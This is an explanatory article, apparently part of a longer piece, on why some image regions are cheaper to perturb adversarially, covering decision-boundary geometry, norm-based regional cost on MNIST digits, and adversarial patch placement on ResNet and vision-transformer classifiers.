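# Why some parts of an image are easier to attack than others: digit shape, similar classes and decision boundaries

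## Adversarial examples, decision boundaries and the cost of changing part of an image

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong while a person still sees the original class. Researchers usually look for the smallest alteration that works, and its size depends heavily on which part of the image the attacker may change.

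A short horizontal line across the gap at the top of a handwritten 4 can turn it into a 9, while the same amount of ink in a corner of the image leaves it a 4 with a smudge beside it. In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) searched for small additions that would change the answer of a neural network that classified 99.4% of test digits correctly. The search could add ink to blank background but could not erase any. For a 4, it added a horizontal line, and the network's answer became 9. For a 3, it added a small line at the top, and the answer became 5.

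Part of the tidiness of these results comes from the method, so they do not establish that the network depends on the same gaps as a human reader. The method included an optional penalty on results that did not resemble real digits, and the line on the 4 was much more pronounced with the penalty switched on. In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) searched for small changes to digits without such a penalty, and the changes they found had no obvious form beyond a faint "erasing-and-rewriting" effect. Some of the insensitive pixels also lie where a person would not expect them. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) includes an example of a 5 that a network classifies as a 3, with a map of how far each pixel can vary without changing that wrong answer. Most background pixels near the edges can vary a lot, but the pixels with the widest range lie on the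 digit itself.

So for a given classifier and a given image, where is the smallest change that works, and why is it there?

### Pixels, scores and the boundary

A grey image is a list of numbers, one brightness per pixel. If each number is a coordinate, the whole image is a single point in a space with one dimension per number. That space has 784 dimensions for a digit image 28 pixels on a side, and 146,523 for the colour photographs that Tabacof and Valle used. A perturbation is the change added to each pixel, and it moves the image from one point to another. An attacker who may alter only part of the image can move it only along the coordinates of that part.

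For each image, the classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and outputs the class with the highest score. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, define the boundary between classes *i* and *j* as the set of images where the two scores are equal, *f*ᵢ(*x*) − *f*ⱼ(*x*) = 0. Ten classes give 45 such pairwise boundaries, but large parts of them don't affect the output because a third class scores higher than both. The decision boundary is the remaining part, where the classifier's two highest scores are equal.

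The class an image starts in is the source class, and the class the attacker pushes it into is the target class. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls an attack targeted if the attacker chooses the target class and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. In an untargeted attack, the nearest stretch of decision boundary determines the target class, so the same 4 might become a 9 if the attacker can change only its top, and some other digit if the attacker can change only its foot.

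A small change can move an image across a decision boundary if it goes in the right direction. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained networks to separate pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. In the median pair, about 90% of test images had an adversarial example. For each of those images, they drew 2,000 random perturbations, up to five times as long as the smallest successful one they had found. At least one of the 2,000 changed the network's answer in only 2.6% of cases. Even a large change in a random direction usually leaves the answer the same, so it makes sense to ask whether it matters where in the image a change is made.

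However, an image can be almost equally easy to attack in several directions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) looked for successive perturbations of CIFAR-10 images, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. In many of these directions, they found the boundary only marginally farther away than at its closest point. A search that reports a single direction may therefore have passed over others that were nearly as close to the boundary.

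### Three measures of size

Which perturbation is smallest depends on how size is measured, and three measures are common. The L0 size of a perturbation is the number of pixels it changes. The L2 size is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any one pixel.

They can disagree about which region is weakest. Let pixel values run from 0 (blank) to 1 (full ink), and suppose that in each of three regions of a digit one perturbation changes the answer. The numbers are invented for the arithmetic:

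| Region | Perturbation | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap at the top | 4 pixels, each up by 0.9 | 4 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Part of the stem | 16 pixels, each down by 0.3 | 16 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Background around the digit | 100 pixels, each up by 0.15 | 100 | 1.5 | 0.15 |

Which region is easiest to attack depends on how the change is measured. It is the gap under L0, the stem under L2, and the background under L-infinity. L-infinity measures only the largest change to any one pixel, so an attack can spread a faint change over many pixels without increasing the measured size. L0 counts only how many pixels change, so the best attack alters a few pixels as strongly as the scale permits.

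None of the three measures matches what a person notices. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show two alterations of a goldfinch photograph that have the same L2 size. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds random noise that nobody can see.

### Regional cost

The regional cost of a set of pixels *S* is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer when only the pixels in *S* may change. Write *F*(*x*) for the classifier's answer on image *x*, and *δ* for the perturbation:

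cost(*S*) = the smallest ‖*δ*‖ such that *δ* is zero outside *S*, every pixel of *x* + *δ* stays between 0 and 1, and *F*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *F*(*x*).

For a targeted attack, the last condition becomes *F*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*, where *t* is the target class. If no permitted change works, the cost is infinite. Fawzi and colleagues define the same minimum for any subspace of the image space, measuring size with the L2 norm. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) calls this minimum the margin in that subspace.

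Adding pixels to a region can never raise its cost, because every earlier perturbation is still available, so a fair comparison needs regions of about the same size. The limits on pixel values also matter a good deal for digits, because a blank pixel can only gain ink and a fully inked one can only lose it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues deliberately drop those limits because they want to measure the distance to the boundary, whether or not the altered image could exist. Their margins can therefore be smaller than the cost for a real image. A successful attack shows only that the cost is no higher than the size of its perturbation, and showing that no smaller perturbation works requires a proof.

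Fawzi and colleagues proved that if an attacker is confined to a random *m*-dimensional subspace of the *d*-dimensional image space, and the decision boundary is flat or bends only gently, the smallest successful perturbation is about √(*d*/*m*) times as long as the smallest one overall. A patch of 7 by 7 pixels in a digit image has 49 of the 784 dimensions, which gives √16, or 4. The theorem does not strictly apply to a patch of pixels, which is not a random subspace, but it gives a rough baseline. A patch of this size is unusually easy to attack if its smallest successful perturbation is much less than four times the whole-image minimum, and unusually hard if it is much more. When the boundary is nearly flat, the class scores and their rates of change are enough to calculate the smallest successful perturbation for each patch.

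Distances to the boundary can differ greatly from such a yardstick. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues built artificial data with 100 dimensions, in which a single direction separated the two classes and the rest was noise, and trained a network on it until the network made no errors on the test data. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the separating direction, 27.9 within a random three-dimensional subspace, and 102 within a three-dimensional subspace at right angles to the separating direction. On real digits, they sorted directions by how finely the change varies across the image. Small changes were enough to reach the boundary if they were broad and smooth, but not if they were fine-grained. Direction therefore matters on digits too, but a smooth change spreads over the whole image, so the measurement doesn't show where on the 4 a small change would be enough to reach the boundary.

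### Why so much of the evidence is about digits

MNIST contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. According to the dataset's page, *THE MNIST DATABASE* by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, its makers scaled each digit to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box, then centred it by its centre of mass in a 28 by 28 pixel image. Grey values run from 0 for background to 255 for full ink, and researchers usually rescale them to between 0 and 1.

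MNIST is convenient for studying regions of an image because the parts of a digit have plain names (a gap, a stem, a tail). Every digit also has roughly the same size and position, so it makes sense to compare two images pixel by pixel. People rarely disagree about the labels, and the machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that humans recognise essentially all the digits. When Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020, MNIST was also the only image dataset on which anyone could train networks to withstand large perturbations, so researchers could study the behaviour of such networks only there.

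The same properties limit what we can learn from the digits. The 20-by-20 box covers 400 of the 784 pixels, so nearly half of every image is empty, and some corner pixels may be blank throughout the training set. In a network that gives every pixel its own weights, the training examples don't affect the weights attached to such a pixel, which stay near their random starting values unless the training method shrinks them. The smudge in the corner is harmless to a person because it is not part of the digit. Such a network has only not seen ink there during training, which is a much weaker reason to expect the smudge to be harmless. Photographs have texture and no such blank margin, and their objects can appear anywhere and at any scale. Distortion sizes measured on digits do not carry over to photographs either, since Tabacof and Valle needed larger and more visible distortions to fool their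 digit classifiers than to fool a network for photographs.

Researchers have also worried that decades of reuse have made results on the test set less reliable. Yadav and Bottou (2019) checked this in *Cold Case* by reconstructing 50,000 test digits that the makers had never distributed. A standard network misclassified 0.82% of the official test images and 1.08% of the recovered ones, and the ranking of classifiers stayed broadly reliable across methods. For the study of weak regions, overuse seems to be a small problem compared with the blank backgrounds.

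### The classifier's boundary and the human one

An adversarial example crosses the classifier's boundary between two classes but not the boundary people would draw between them. The classifier's scores define its boundary exactly, but nobody has a formula for the one that separates the images people call a 4 from those they call a 9. The 4 with its gap closed is not an adversarial example because it crosses both boundaries: the network now classifies it as a 9, and any reasonable reader would too.

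Tramèr and colleagues estimated how far digits are from the human boundary, where people start to see a different digit. For each digit, they found the most similar training image of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and copied selected clusters of differing pixels from it into the digit. Forty people then labelled 100 images each, half of them unaltered. Readers agreed unanimously on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. For 55 of the 100 altered digits, at least 70% of readers agreed on a new label. The median successful alteration changed 25 pixels, about 3% of the image, and one 3 became a 5 after 20 pixels changed. These pixel counts are upper limits, because a better search might find smaller changes that work.

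An image can also lie between the two boundaries when people see a new digit but the classifier's answer has not changed. Adversarial training makes this more common. This method repeatedly uses an attack to generate perturbed versions of the training images and trains the network on them with their original labels, so that its answer stays the same for perturbations up to a chosen size. NIST counts it among the few defences that have remained effective, though it requires extra computation and usually loses some accuracy on unaltered images. Tramèr and colleagues tested networks on alterations that changed the human label without changing any pixel by more than 0.3. An ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that same size never gave it.

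A mathematically correct guarantee of robustness can still cover images whose label has changed for people. One published network had such a guarantee, of at least 87% accuracy on the test set when every pixel could change by up to 0.4. On 50 alterations that one of the researchers drew by hand within that limit, the network agreed with human readers 12% of the time.

The mismatch also appears in ordinary classifiers. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack* (2019) shows images exactly on a classifier's boundary, many of which a person would clearly place in one class. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) measures the true boundary without asking people to label images. It uses a generator that produces images with known labels, and changes the generator's hidden settings until the correct label changes. The distance to the true boundary describes how hard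 an image is, regardless of the classifier.

Each region therefore has two thresholds, the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer and the smallest change that alters a human reader's. If both are small for the gap in a 4, the classifier is doing roughly what it should, since a small change there makes a 9. The regions that need explaining are those where a much smaller change alters the classifier's answer than a person's.

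Some parts of an image may be easier to attack for several reasons, and more than one may apply to the same image. The shape of the digit may matter, because some classes differ only by a short stroke or a gap. Some pairs of classes, such as 4 and 9, may be similar across the whole image. The decision boundary may tilt or curve towards an image in directions that do not correspond to any visible feature. Local structure, such as edges and texture, may matter more than blank areas because networks combine evidence from small patches. The training examples and any perturbations added to them may also determine which pixels most affect the classification.

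## How the score gap and the gradient set the cost of each region

When the decision boundary near an image is flat, an exact formula gives the regional cost from the score gap and the gradient. The score gap is the score of the class the classifier chose minus the score of a rival class. The gradient measures how fast that gap changes as each pixel changes. A region is easy to attack if the gap is small or the gradient inside the region is large.

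### The formula for a linear classifier

A linear classifier computes each class score as a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The score gap is then a weighted sum too, so each pixel *i* has a fixed weight *w*ᵢ, and the list of these weights is the gradient. If the gap starts at *g* and the attacker adds *δ*ᵢ to each pixel in region *S*, the new gap is

*g* + Σ *w*ᵢ*δ*ᵢ, summed over the pixels in *S*.

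The image reaches the decision boundary when the score gap falls to zero, so the attacker needs the smallest change that lowers the gap by its initial value, *g*.

Under L2, the best attack changes each pixel in proportion to its weight, in whichever direction lowers the gap. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a perturbation of Euclidean length *r* can lower the gap by at most *r* times ‖*w*_S‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared weights in *S*, and proportional changes achieve that maximum. Under L-infinity, only the largest change counts, so the attacker gains nothing by changing any pixel less than the others. The best attack moves every pixel in the region by the same amount *ε*, which lowers the gap by *ε* times ‖*w*_S‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights. This gives

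L2 cost of *S* = *g* / ‖*w*_S‖₂

L-infinity cost of *S* = *g* / ‖*w*_S‖₁

In a region of two pixels with weights 3 and 4, the gradient has length 5. If the score gap is 1, the smallest L2 change that closes it is 1/5, or 0.2, with the pixels changing by 0.12 and 0.16. The absolute weights add up to 7, so the smallest L-infinity change is 1/7, or about 0.14, in both pixels.

*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) proves the general version. If a perturbation's size is its *p*-norm, the smallest size needed to close the gap is the gap divided by the *q*-norm of the gradient inside the region, where 1/*p* + 1/*q* = 1. The two formulas above are the cases *p* = 2 and *p* = ∞.

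The formula also shows why attacking a single region never takes a smaller perturbation than attacking the whole image, because including more pixels only adds terms to the sum in the denominator.

### Each region has its own cheapest rival

With more than two classes, each rival class has its own score gap and gradient. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) calculates the size of the change needed to reach each rival and takes the smallest. The calculation for a region is the same, but it uses only the part of each gradient inside that region.

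Suppose a classifier sees a 4, with a score gap of 6 to class 9 and 10 to class 1. Compare the opening at the top of the digit with its left arm, using invented gradients and leaving out the other seven rivals:

| Region | Rival | Score gap | Gradient length in the region | L2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top opening | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Top opening | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Left arm | 9 | 6 | 0.6 | 10 |
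| Left arm | 1 | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |

The shortest perturbation that changes the classification has length 2 in the opening, where it produces a 9, and length 2.5 in the arm, where it produces a 1. Class 9 has the second-highest score for this image, but an attacker who can change only the arm would need a perturbation four times as long to reach 9 as to reach 1. We therefore can't predict from the classifier's scores alone which class a local attack will produce.

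If an attacker can change both regions instead of only the opening, the gradient towards 9 has length √(3² + 0.6²), about 3.06, and the cost falls slightly, from 2 to 1.96.

### What an even gradient would cost

For a single rival class, the formula gives a baseline for comparing regions. Squared gradient values add up across the image, so each region has a share of the total. An attack limited to that region needs an L2 perturbation 1/√share times as large as an attack on the whole image. A region with a quarter of the squared gradient needs a perturbation twice as large, and one with 1% needs a perturbation ten times as large. For L-infinity, the multiplier is one divided by the region's share of the absolute gradient.

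If every pixel had a weight of the same size, a block of 7 by 7 pixels would hold a sixteenth of both totals. An attack on the block would then need a perturbation 4 times as large as an attack on the whole image under L2, the same factor as for a random subspace of that size, and 16 times as large under L-infinity. Each pixel in the block would have to change 16 times as much under both norms. The L2 factor is smaller because the L2 norm also depends on how many pixels change, whereas L-infinity measures only the largest change to any pixel.

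Suppose that the opening and the arm of the 4 are both 7 by 7 blocks, and that over the whole image the gradients towards 9 and towards 1 both have length 5. The whole-image cost is then 6/5, or 1.2. If the gradient were spread evenly, each block would have a cost of 4.8. The opening has a cost of only 2 because it holds 36% of the squared gradient towards 9, instead of a sixteenth. The arm holds 1.4% of it, so its cost would be very high if 9 were the only other class. Its cost is still well under 4.8 because it holds 64% of the squared gradient towards 1. So a region can be easy to attack because it matters for the nearest class, or because it matters for a class that is farther away overall.

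### Random sets of pixels stay close to this baseline

Real gradients vary from pixel to pixel, but Godfrey and colleagues show that *m* pixels picked at random from *d* contain, on average, *m*/*d* of the squared gradient, however uneven it is.

They tested the prediction on a small network for MNIST, a larger one for CIFAR-10 and a standard one for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. For each image they drew a new random set of pixel values and attacked only those, using projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps along the gradient and pulls the perturbation back whenever it exceeds the size limit. They then plotted the attack's success rate against the size limit, with one curve for each number of available values. The curves lay far apart, but they almost coincided after the size limit was multiplied by √(*m*/*d*) for L2, or by *m*/*d* for L-infinity.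 On ImageNet, success fell significantly only when the attacker had less than about 10% of the values.

The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues, which gives a factor of about √(*d*/*m*) for random subspaces, comes from the same calculation. In the linear case, they use the gradient's projection onto the subspace to express the ratio between the smallest successful perturbation within the subspace and the smallest overall. They then show that a random projection nearly always keeps close to its expected share of the gradient. The approximation is fairly loose for small subspaces. For 49 of 784 dimensions and a single rival class, their bounds put the factor between roughly 3.1 and 5.5 with at least 90% probability.

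In practice, the estimate was much more accurate than the bounds guaranteed. Fawzi and colleagues divided the measured factor by √(*d*/*m*) and averaged the result over 1,000 images, so a perfect prediction would give 1. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, the average was 1.01 (standard deviation 0.12) in subspaces with a sixteenth of the dimensions and 1.05 (standard deviation 0.34) in subspaces with a hundredth. Two ImageNet networks both averaged 1.04 in subspaces with a hundredth of the dimensions, with much less spread.

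### Why a block of pixels is different

A typical direction in a random subspace mixes a little of every pixel in the image. The subspace therefore captures a share of the gradient roughly proportional to its number of dimensions, wherever the gradient is concentrated. But a block is a set of adjacent pixels, so it might contain most of the gradient or almost none. A block in the blank corner of a digit has the same number of dimensions as one over the opening of a 4, so the theorem gives the same result for both.

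Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, replace the number of dimensions with a direct measure of how well the subspace aligns with the gradient. They divide the length of the gradient's projection onto the subspace by the gradient's full length. For a random subspace this ratio is about √(*m*/*d*), the same as the earlier factor. For a subspace at right angles to the gradient it is zero, and they point out that for some classifiers no perturbation in such a subspace, however large, will reach the boundary.

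They also show how to find subspaces that are much better than random ones. They collect the gradient directions for many images and find the directions that account for the most variation among them. If a few of these account for a large part of the variation, they span a low-dimensional subspace that is well aligned with the gradient for most images. The same reasoning applies to regions. If most 4s have large gradients at the top, the top is a weak region for 4s in general, but if the large gradients are in a different place for each 4, the weak regions are specific to individual images.

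Fawzi and colleagues also tested a subspace that wasn't strictly random. They built it from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and scales, and it had 228 times fewer dimensions than the image. A perturbation made only of these words changed a network's classification to "pineapple" and was invisible to the eye. They suggest that the theory roughly holds for structured subspaces whose statistics are close to random. But unlike a block, which is confined to one part of the image, their words could appear anywhere in the photograph.

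The even-gradient baseline uses only the number of pixels, so it contains no information about what the image shows. If every block of 49 pixels needed a perturbation about four times the whole-image minimum, location would make no difference. But some blocks need far less than that and others far more. For a linear classifier, explaining these differences means explaining why the gradient is large in some places and small in others. A large gradient doesn't have to mean that the pixels are meaningful to a person.

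### When the boundary is curved

Neural networks are not linear, so their gradient changes as the image changes. But many are linear in pieces. A common building block, the ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs on unchanged. As long as no ReLU switches between these two states, the network behaves as a linear classifier.

*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) uses this to calculate the exact size of the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary for some images, even though the general problem is computationally intractable. The linear formula is exact if the boundary point it gives is closer to the image than the edge of the surrounding linear piece. If the edge is closer, the distance to it is a guaranteed lower limit on the size of the change needed.

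When the boundary lies beyond the first piece, *DeepFool* applies the formula repeatedly. At each step it calculates the gap and gradient for every rival class at the current image, then moves the image to where the nearest boundary would be if the classifier were linear. It stops when the classifier's answer changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that the method is greedy and may miss the true minimum, so its result is an upper limit on the size of the smallest change that alters the answer. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) uses a version that keeps every step inside a chosen subspace. The same restriction could be used to estimate the smallest change that alters the answer when only one block of pixels may be modified.

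Dohmatob and colleagues bound the error of a single application of the formula for two classes, assuming a limit on how quickly the gradient can change. If the image is close enough to the boundary, the L2 change an attacker actually needs is at most twice what the formula gives. The distance that counts as close enough shrinks with *a*², where *a* is the alignment between the region and the gradient. For a block of 7 by 7 pixels, *a* is 1/4 if the gradient is spread evenly over the image, so the image has to be 16 times closer to the boundary than it would for an attack on the whole image. An attacker with a poorly aligned region has to travel farther, which gives the gradient more room to change. The formula is therefore more trustworthy for regions with a large share of the gradient than for regions that look safe. A region with no gradient at the starting image might acquire some once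 its pixels begin to change.

Fawzi and colleagues' condition limits how curved the boundary can be. At each point of the boundary, they take the largest ball that fits on one side and touches the boundary there, and they define curvature as one divided by the radius of the smallest such ball. For 49 of 784 dimensions, their theorem requires that radius to be at least 80 times the distance from the image to the boundary. The condition applies to each pair of classes separately, and only to rivals that are near enough to matter. The corners where two pairwise boundaries meet can be arbitrarily sharp.

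They could not measure this curvature directly in so many dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three networks. In these slices, the boundaries looked nearly flat except at the corners. More recently, Paiton and colleagues measured curvature at boundary points near 50 CIFAR-10 images and found that every boundary they examined bends towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. The curvature was notably larger in subspaces built from the directions where the boundary is closest than in random subspaces.

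This helps explain why the √(*d*/*m*) factor fits random subspaces so well, but it gives less reason to expect a good fit in weak regions. If a region is weak because it contains directions in which the boundary is close, the boundary may also be more curved there. But the attacker doesn't have to go as far, so the curvature has less effect. Neither set of measurements used blocks of pixels, so it is unclear whether the greater curvature or the shorter distance matters more.

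### Pixels that cannot leave their range

The linear formula also assumes that every pixel's value can change by any amount in either direction. According to *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019), about 82% of the pixels in MNIST images are near 0 and another 8% are near 1, so roughly nine in ten can change in only one direction.

The effect on a region can be large. For example, the gradient towards 9 at the top opening of the 4 might come entirely from nine blank pixels with weights of size 1, which gives it a length of √9, or 3, as before. If adding ink to each of these pixels lowers the gap, the attacker can close the gap of 6 by adding 2/3 to each, for a total L2 change of 2.

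Suppose that three of the nine pixels would lower the gap only if they lost ink. The attacker can't use them because they are already blank. The other six have to go from blank to full ink, which raises the cost to √6, or about 2.45. If four of the nine are unusable, the other five can lower the gap by at most 5, which isn't enough to reach class 9. Class 1 is also out of reach, because its gap is 10 and a gradient of length 0.5 spread over 49 pixels can lower it by at most 3.5. With only these two rivals, the true cost of the opening is then infinite, although the formula still gives 2.

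The limits are easy enough to include for a linear classifier. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) adds them to the minimisation, solves it once for each rival class and keeps the smallest result. It applies the same method to neural networks by treating them as linear near the image.

The limits may matter less than this example suggests. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, attacked adversarially trained MNIST networks with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, first keeping pixels within the valid range and then letting them leave it. On the original digits, accuracy under attack was 95.1% both times. They also trained and tested a network on digits whose pixels were all exactly 0 or 1. For such an image, dropping the limits doubles the range of permitted changes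 at every pixel and so multiplies their total volume by 2⁷⁸⁴, yet accuracy under attack fell only from 98.1% to 96.1%. They concluded that this volume does not explain why some versions of a dataset are easier to defend than others.

However, their attacks could change every pixel, and a limit of 0.3 leaves most of the range unused. Attacks on small regions need larger changes per pixel. If an L-infinity attack on the whole image succeeds with 0.1 per pixel, the even-gradient baseline for a 7 by 7 block is 1.6, which is more than a pixel can change. The range probably matters little when an attack covers the whole digit, but a good deal when it covers only a small part. Scattered pixels may be an intermediate case. Godfrey and colleagues kept all pixel values within the valid range, and their rescaled curves for MNIST still lined up.

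### Counting the changed pixels

If pixel values have no limits, an attacker on a linear classifier needs to change only one pixel in almost any region (an L0 distance of 1), because a large enough change to a single pixel with a non-zero weight will close any gap. With limits, the attacker can work out how much each pixel could lower the gap within its range, then change the most effective pixels first until the total reduction reaches *g*. If the attacker can use all nine pixels in the opening of the 4, changing six of them from blank to full ink is enough.

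A targeted attack on a neural network is harder, since the target class must score higher than every other class and the gradient keeps changing. Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* that the attacker should still need to change only about as many pixels as there are classes, which is about ten for digits.

The argument starts with two images, such as a 7 that the attacker wants to alter and any image that the network classifies as a 3. Moving in a straight line from the first image to the second changes every pixel where they differ, and the network's ten scores follow a path from their values for the 7 to their values for the 3. In a ReLU network, this path consists of straight segments. The attacker then returns to the 7 and tries to make the scores follow the same path by changing only ten of its pixels.

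Within one linear piece of the network, a ten-by-ten table of numbers converts changes in the ten pixels into changes in the ten scores. Ten equations in ten unknowns normally have exactly one solution, so one combination of pixel changes moves the scores in the required direction. The attacker follows it until a ReLU switches or the path bends, then solves the new equations and continues. At the end, the altered 7 has exactly the same scores as the 3. The attacker may have changed the ten pixels thousands of times and by enormous amounts, but the L0 size is still ten. Under L2, those changes could add up to a very large perturbation, so we can't use this argument to estimate the L2 size an attack needs.

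The procedure can get stuck when the attacker crosses the point where a ReLU switches and the new equations give a direction straight back across it. Changing one extra pixel solves this, because ten equations with eleven unknowns leave a choice of directions, some of which lead onwards. The steps might also keep getting shorter and never reach the end of the path. Shamir and colleagues haven't proved that this can't happen, but the extra pixel lets the attacker try again with a different random choice.

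One experiment tested the method on a small MNIST network with 95.72% accuracy. It changed only the 11 pixels whose values vary most across the training images, and made 1,000 attempts for each target digit. Many attempts failed, but different changes to those 11 pixels made the network classify a 7 as each of the other digits. The experiment found no successful attack with 10 pixels.

Location still matters under L0, even though the argument lets the attacker choose any ten or eleven pixels, because two of its assumptions can fail for images. The first is that the equations have a solution, which they won't if the chosen pixels have no influence on the scores, as may be true in a blank corner. The second is that pixels can take any value, positive or negative. Image pixels have a limited range, so Shamir and colleagues say that their analysis does not apply directly to images. They suggest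 changing more pixels by smaller amounts, but leave open how many more are needed. That number depends on how much each pixel can change the scores within its range, so the gradient matters for L0 as well.

A simpler calculation in the same paper shows that having more pixels to choose from itself helps an attacker. Twenty flat boundaries can divide the input space into about a million cells. To reach a particular cell, the attacker must push the input in the right direction relative to all twenty boundaries, and there are 2²⁰ possible combinations of directions. Changing any two input values can produce exactly 40 of these combinations. With 250 input values there are 31,125 pairs, which together covered about 35% of the combinations in an experiment with random weights. A block of 49 pixels has only 1,176 pairs, which can cover at most 4.5%, so changing two pixels would be enough much less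 often.

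## Where classifiers are weakest in photographs

In photographs, attacks usually work better when they change the main object rather than the background. Convolutional networks, which build up their answer from small overlapping windows of the image, are also easier to attack at the centre than at the edges. The measured gap is rarely larger than a factor of three, and part of it comes from how researchers chose the regions and searched for attacks.

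### The same patch in thousands of places

An adversarial patch is a small square of pixels that an attacker pastes over part of an image. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) built PatchMap, a record of how the same patch affects a classifier at different positions. They used existing patches, each optimised to make a classifier predict one target class, such as "plate" or "electric guitar". They pasted these into 224 × 224 pixel ImageNet photographs at 12,544 grid positions and in three sizes. The classifier was ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers.

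For most images that the network had classified correctly, at least one location produced a wrong answer:

| Side of patch | Share of image | Images fooled at some location, "plate" | Images fooled at some location, "electric guitar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels | 5.0% | 84% | 94% |
| 25 pixels | 1.2% | 79% | 82% |
| 10 pixels | 0.2% | 69% | 71% |

Kimhi and colleagues describe the smallest patch as about 2% of the image, but 100 of 50,176 pixels is 0.2%.

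These rates are based on the best of thousands of attempts, so they don't measure how much the locations differ. If a patch had a 1% chance of working at each of 100 unrelated locations, it would work in at least one of them 63% of the time. Neighbouring locations on a real photograph are related, but the best of many attempts will still look far better than a typical one.

A fairer comparison uses one placement per image. Kimhi and colleagues placed the 50-pixel "plate" patch at random, and it fooled ResNet-50 on 39% of images. The rate rose to 46% when they used a segmentation network, which labels each pixel by object type, to place the patch where it covered the most object. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, it rose from 36% to 39%. Across all the patches and networks in their table, aiming at the object added 2 to 7 percentage points to the success rate.

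Location matters more for small patches. Halving the side of the "plate" patch to 25 pixels cut its success rate on ResNet-50 from 39% to 19% at random locations, but only from 84% to 79% at the best location.

Pasting a patch over an object also hides the object. A plain grey square over a bird's head might cause some of the same errors, and the experiment had no such control, so we can't tell how much of the 7-point gain comes from the patch's pattern. However, the segmentation network was trained on only twenty kinds of object, so it probably missed many of the objects in ImageNet photographs, which would make aiming at the object look less useful than it is.

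The map is also less complete than it looks from the grid. The reported 110 million runs of the network cover about 0.6% of the 19 billion possible combinations of image, patch, size and position. Leaving out patches that would extend past the edge of the image can't explain a gap this large.

In the example maps, most of the locations where a patch did the most damage were on the object, but much of the object was not especially weak. Where one patch failed, a different pattern might have worked.

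### A new patch for each position

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) avoided this last problem by optimising a new patch for each image and position. The patch was 16 by 16 pixels, about 0.5% of the image, and its pixels could take any permitted value. The success rate at a position therefore estimates the share of images that some patch there can make the model misclassify. The true share may be higher, because the search can miss patches that would work.

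Gu and colleagues compared ResNets with DeiT, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square tiles and lets every tile exchange information with every other. They trained both kinds of network with the same settings and aligned each patch with one of DeiT's 196 tiles. A single patch fooled ResNet-50 on 31% of images and the similarly sized DeiT-small on 62%.

On the ResNets, patches near the centre worked clearly better than patches near the edges. Gu and colleagues found that the centre was still the weakest part in images whose main objects were in the corners, so the pattern doesn't seem to arise simply because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. They suggest that pixels in the centre affect more of a ResNet's neurons than pixels in the corners do. On DeiT, the success rate was similar everywhere, including on images with the object in the middle. They attribute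 this to the way DeiT's tiles interact equally with one another.

So a convolutional network can be weak in one part of the frame regardless of what the photograph shows there. This makes comparisons between object and background harder to interpret in ordinary photographs, because the object is usually in the centre.

Hiding image content explains little of why such small patches succeed. When Gu and colleagues applied severe natural distortions, such as noise, to 32 random tiles, the error rate was only 3.7% for ResNet-50 and 1.8% for DeiT-small. However, those tiles were scattered, whereas a 50-pixel patch covers the area of about ten tiles in one block and can hide an entire small object.

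For a transformer, the patch's alignment with the tiles also matters. When Gu and colleagues placed patches without regard to the grid, success on DeiT-small fell from 62% to 48%. They also moved finished patches on the smaller DeiT-tiny without optimising them again. Patches shifted sideways by one tile still worked 29% of the time, but those shifted by one pixel worked only 2.5% of the time. The same patch can therefore give very different results in two almost identical regions.

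It is unclear whether vulnerability is spread as evenly across the image in newer transformers. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tested patches designed for convolutional networks on several transformers but left the effect of placement for future work. Success rates ranged from 40% to almost 100%, with 65% for DINOv3, one of the more recent models.

### One pixel on the object or the background

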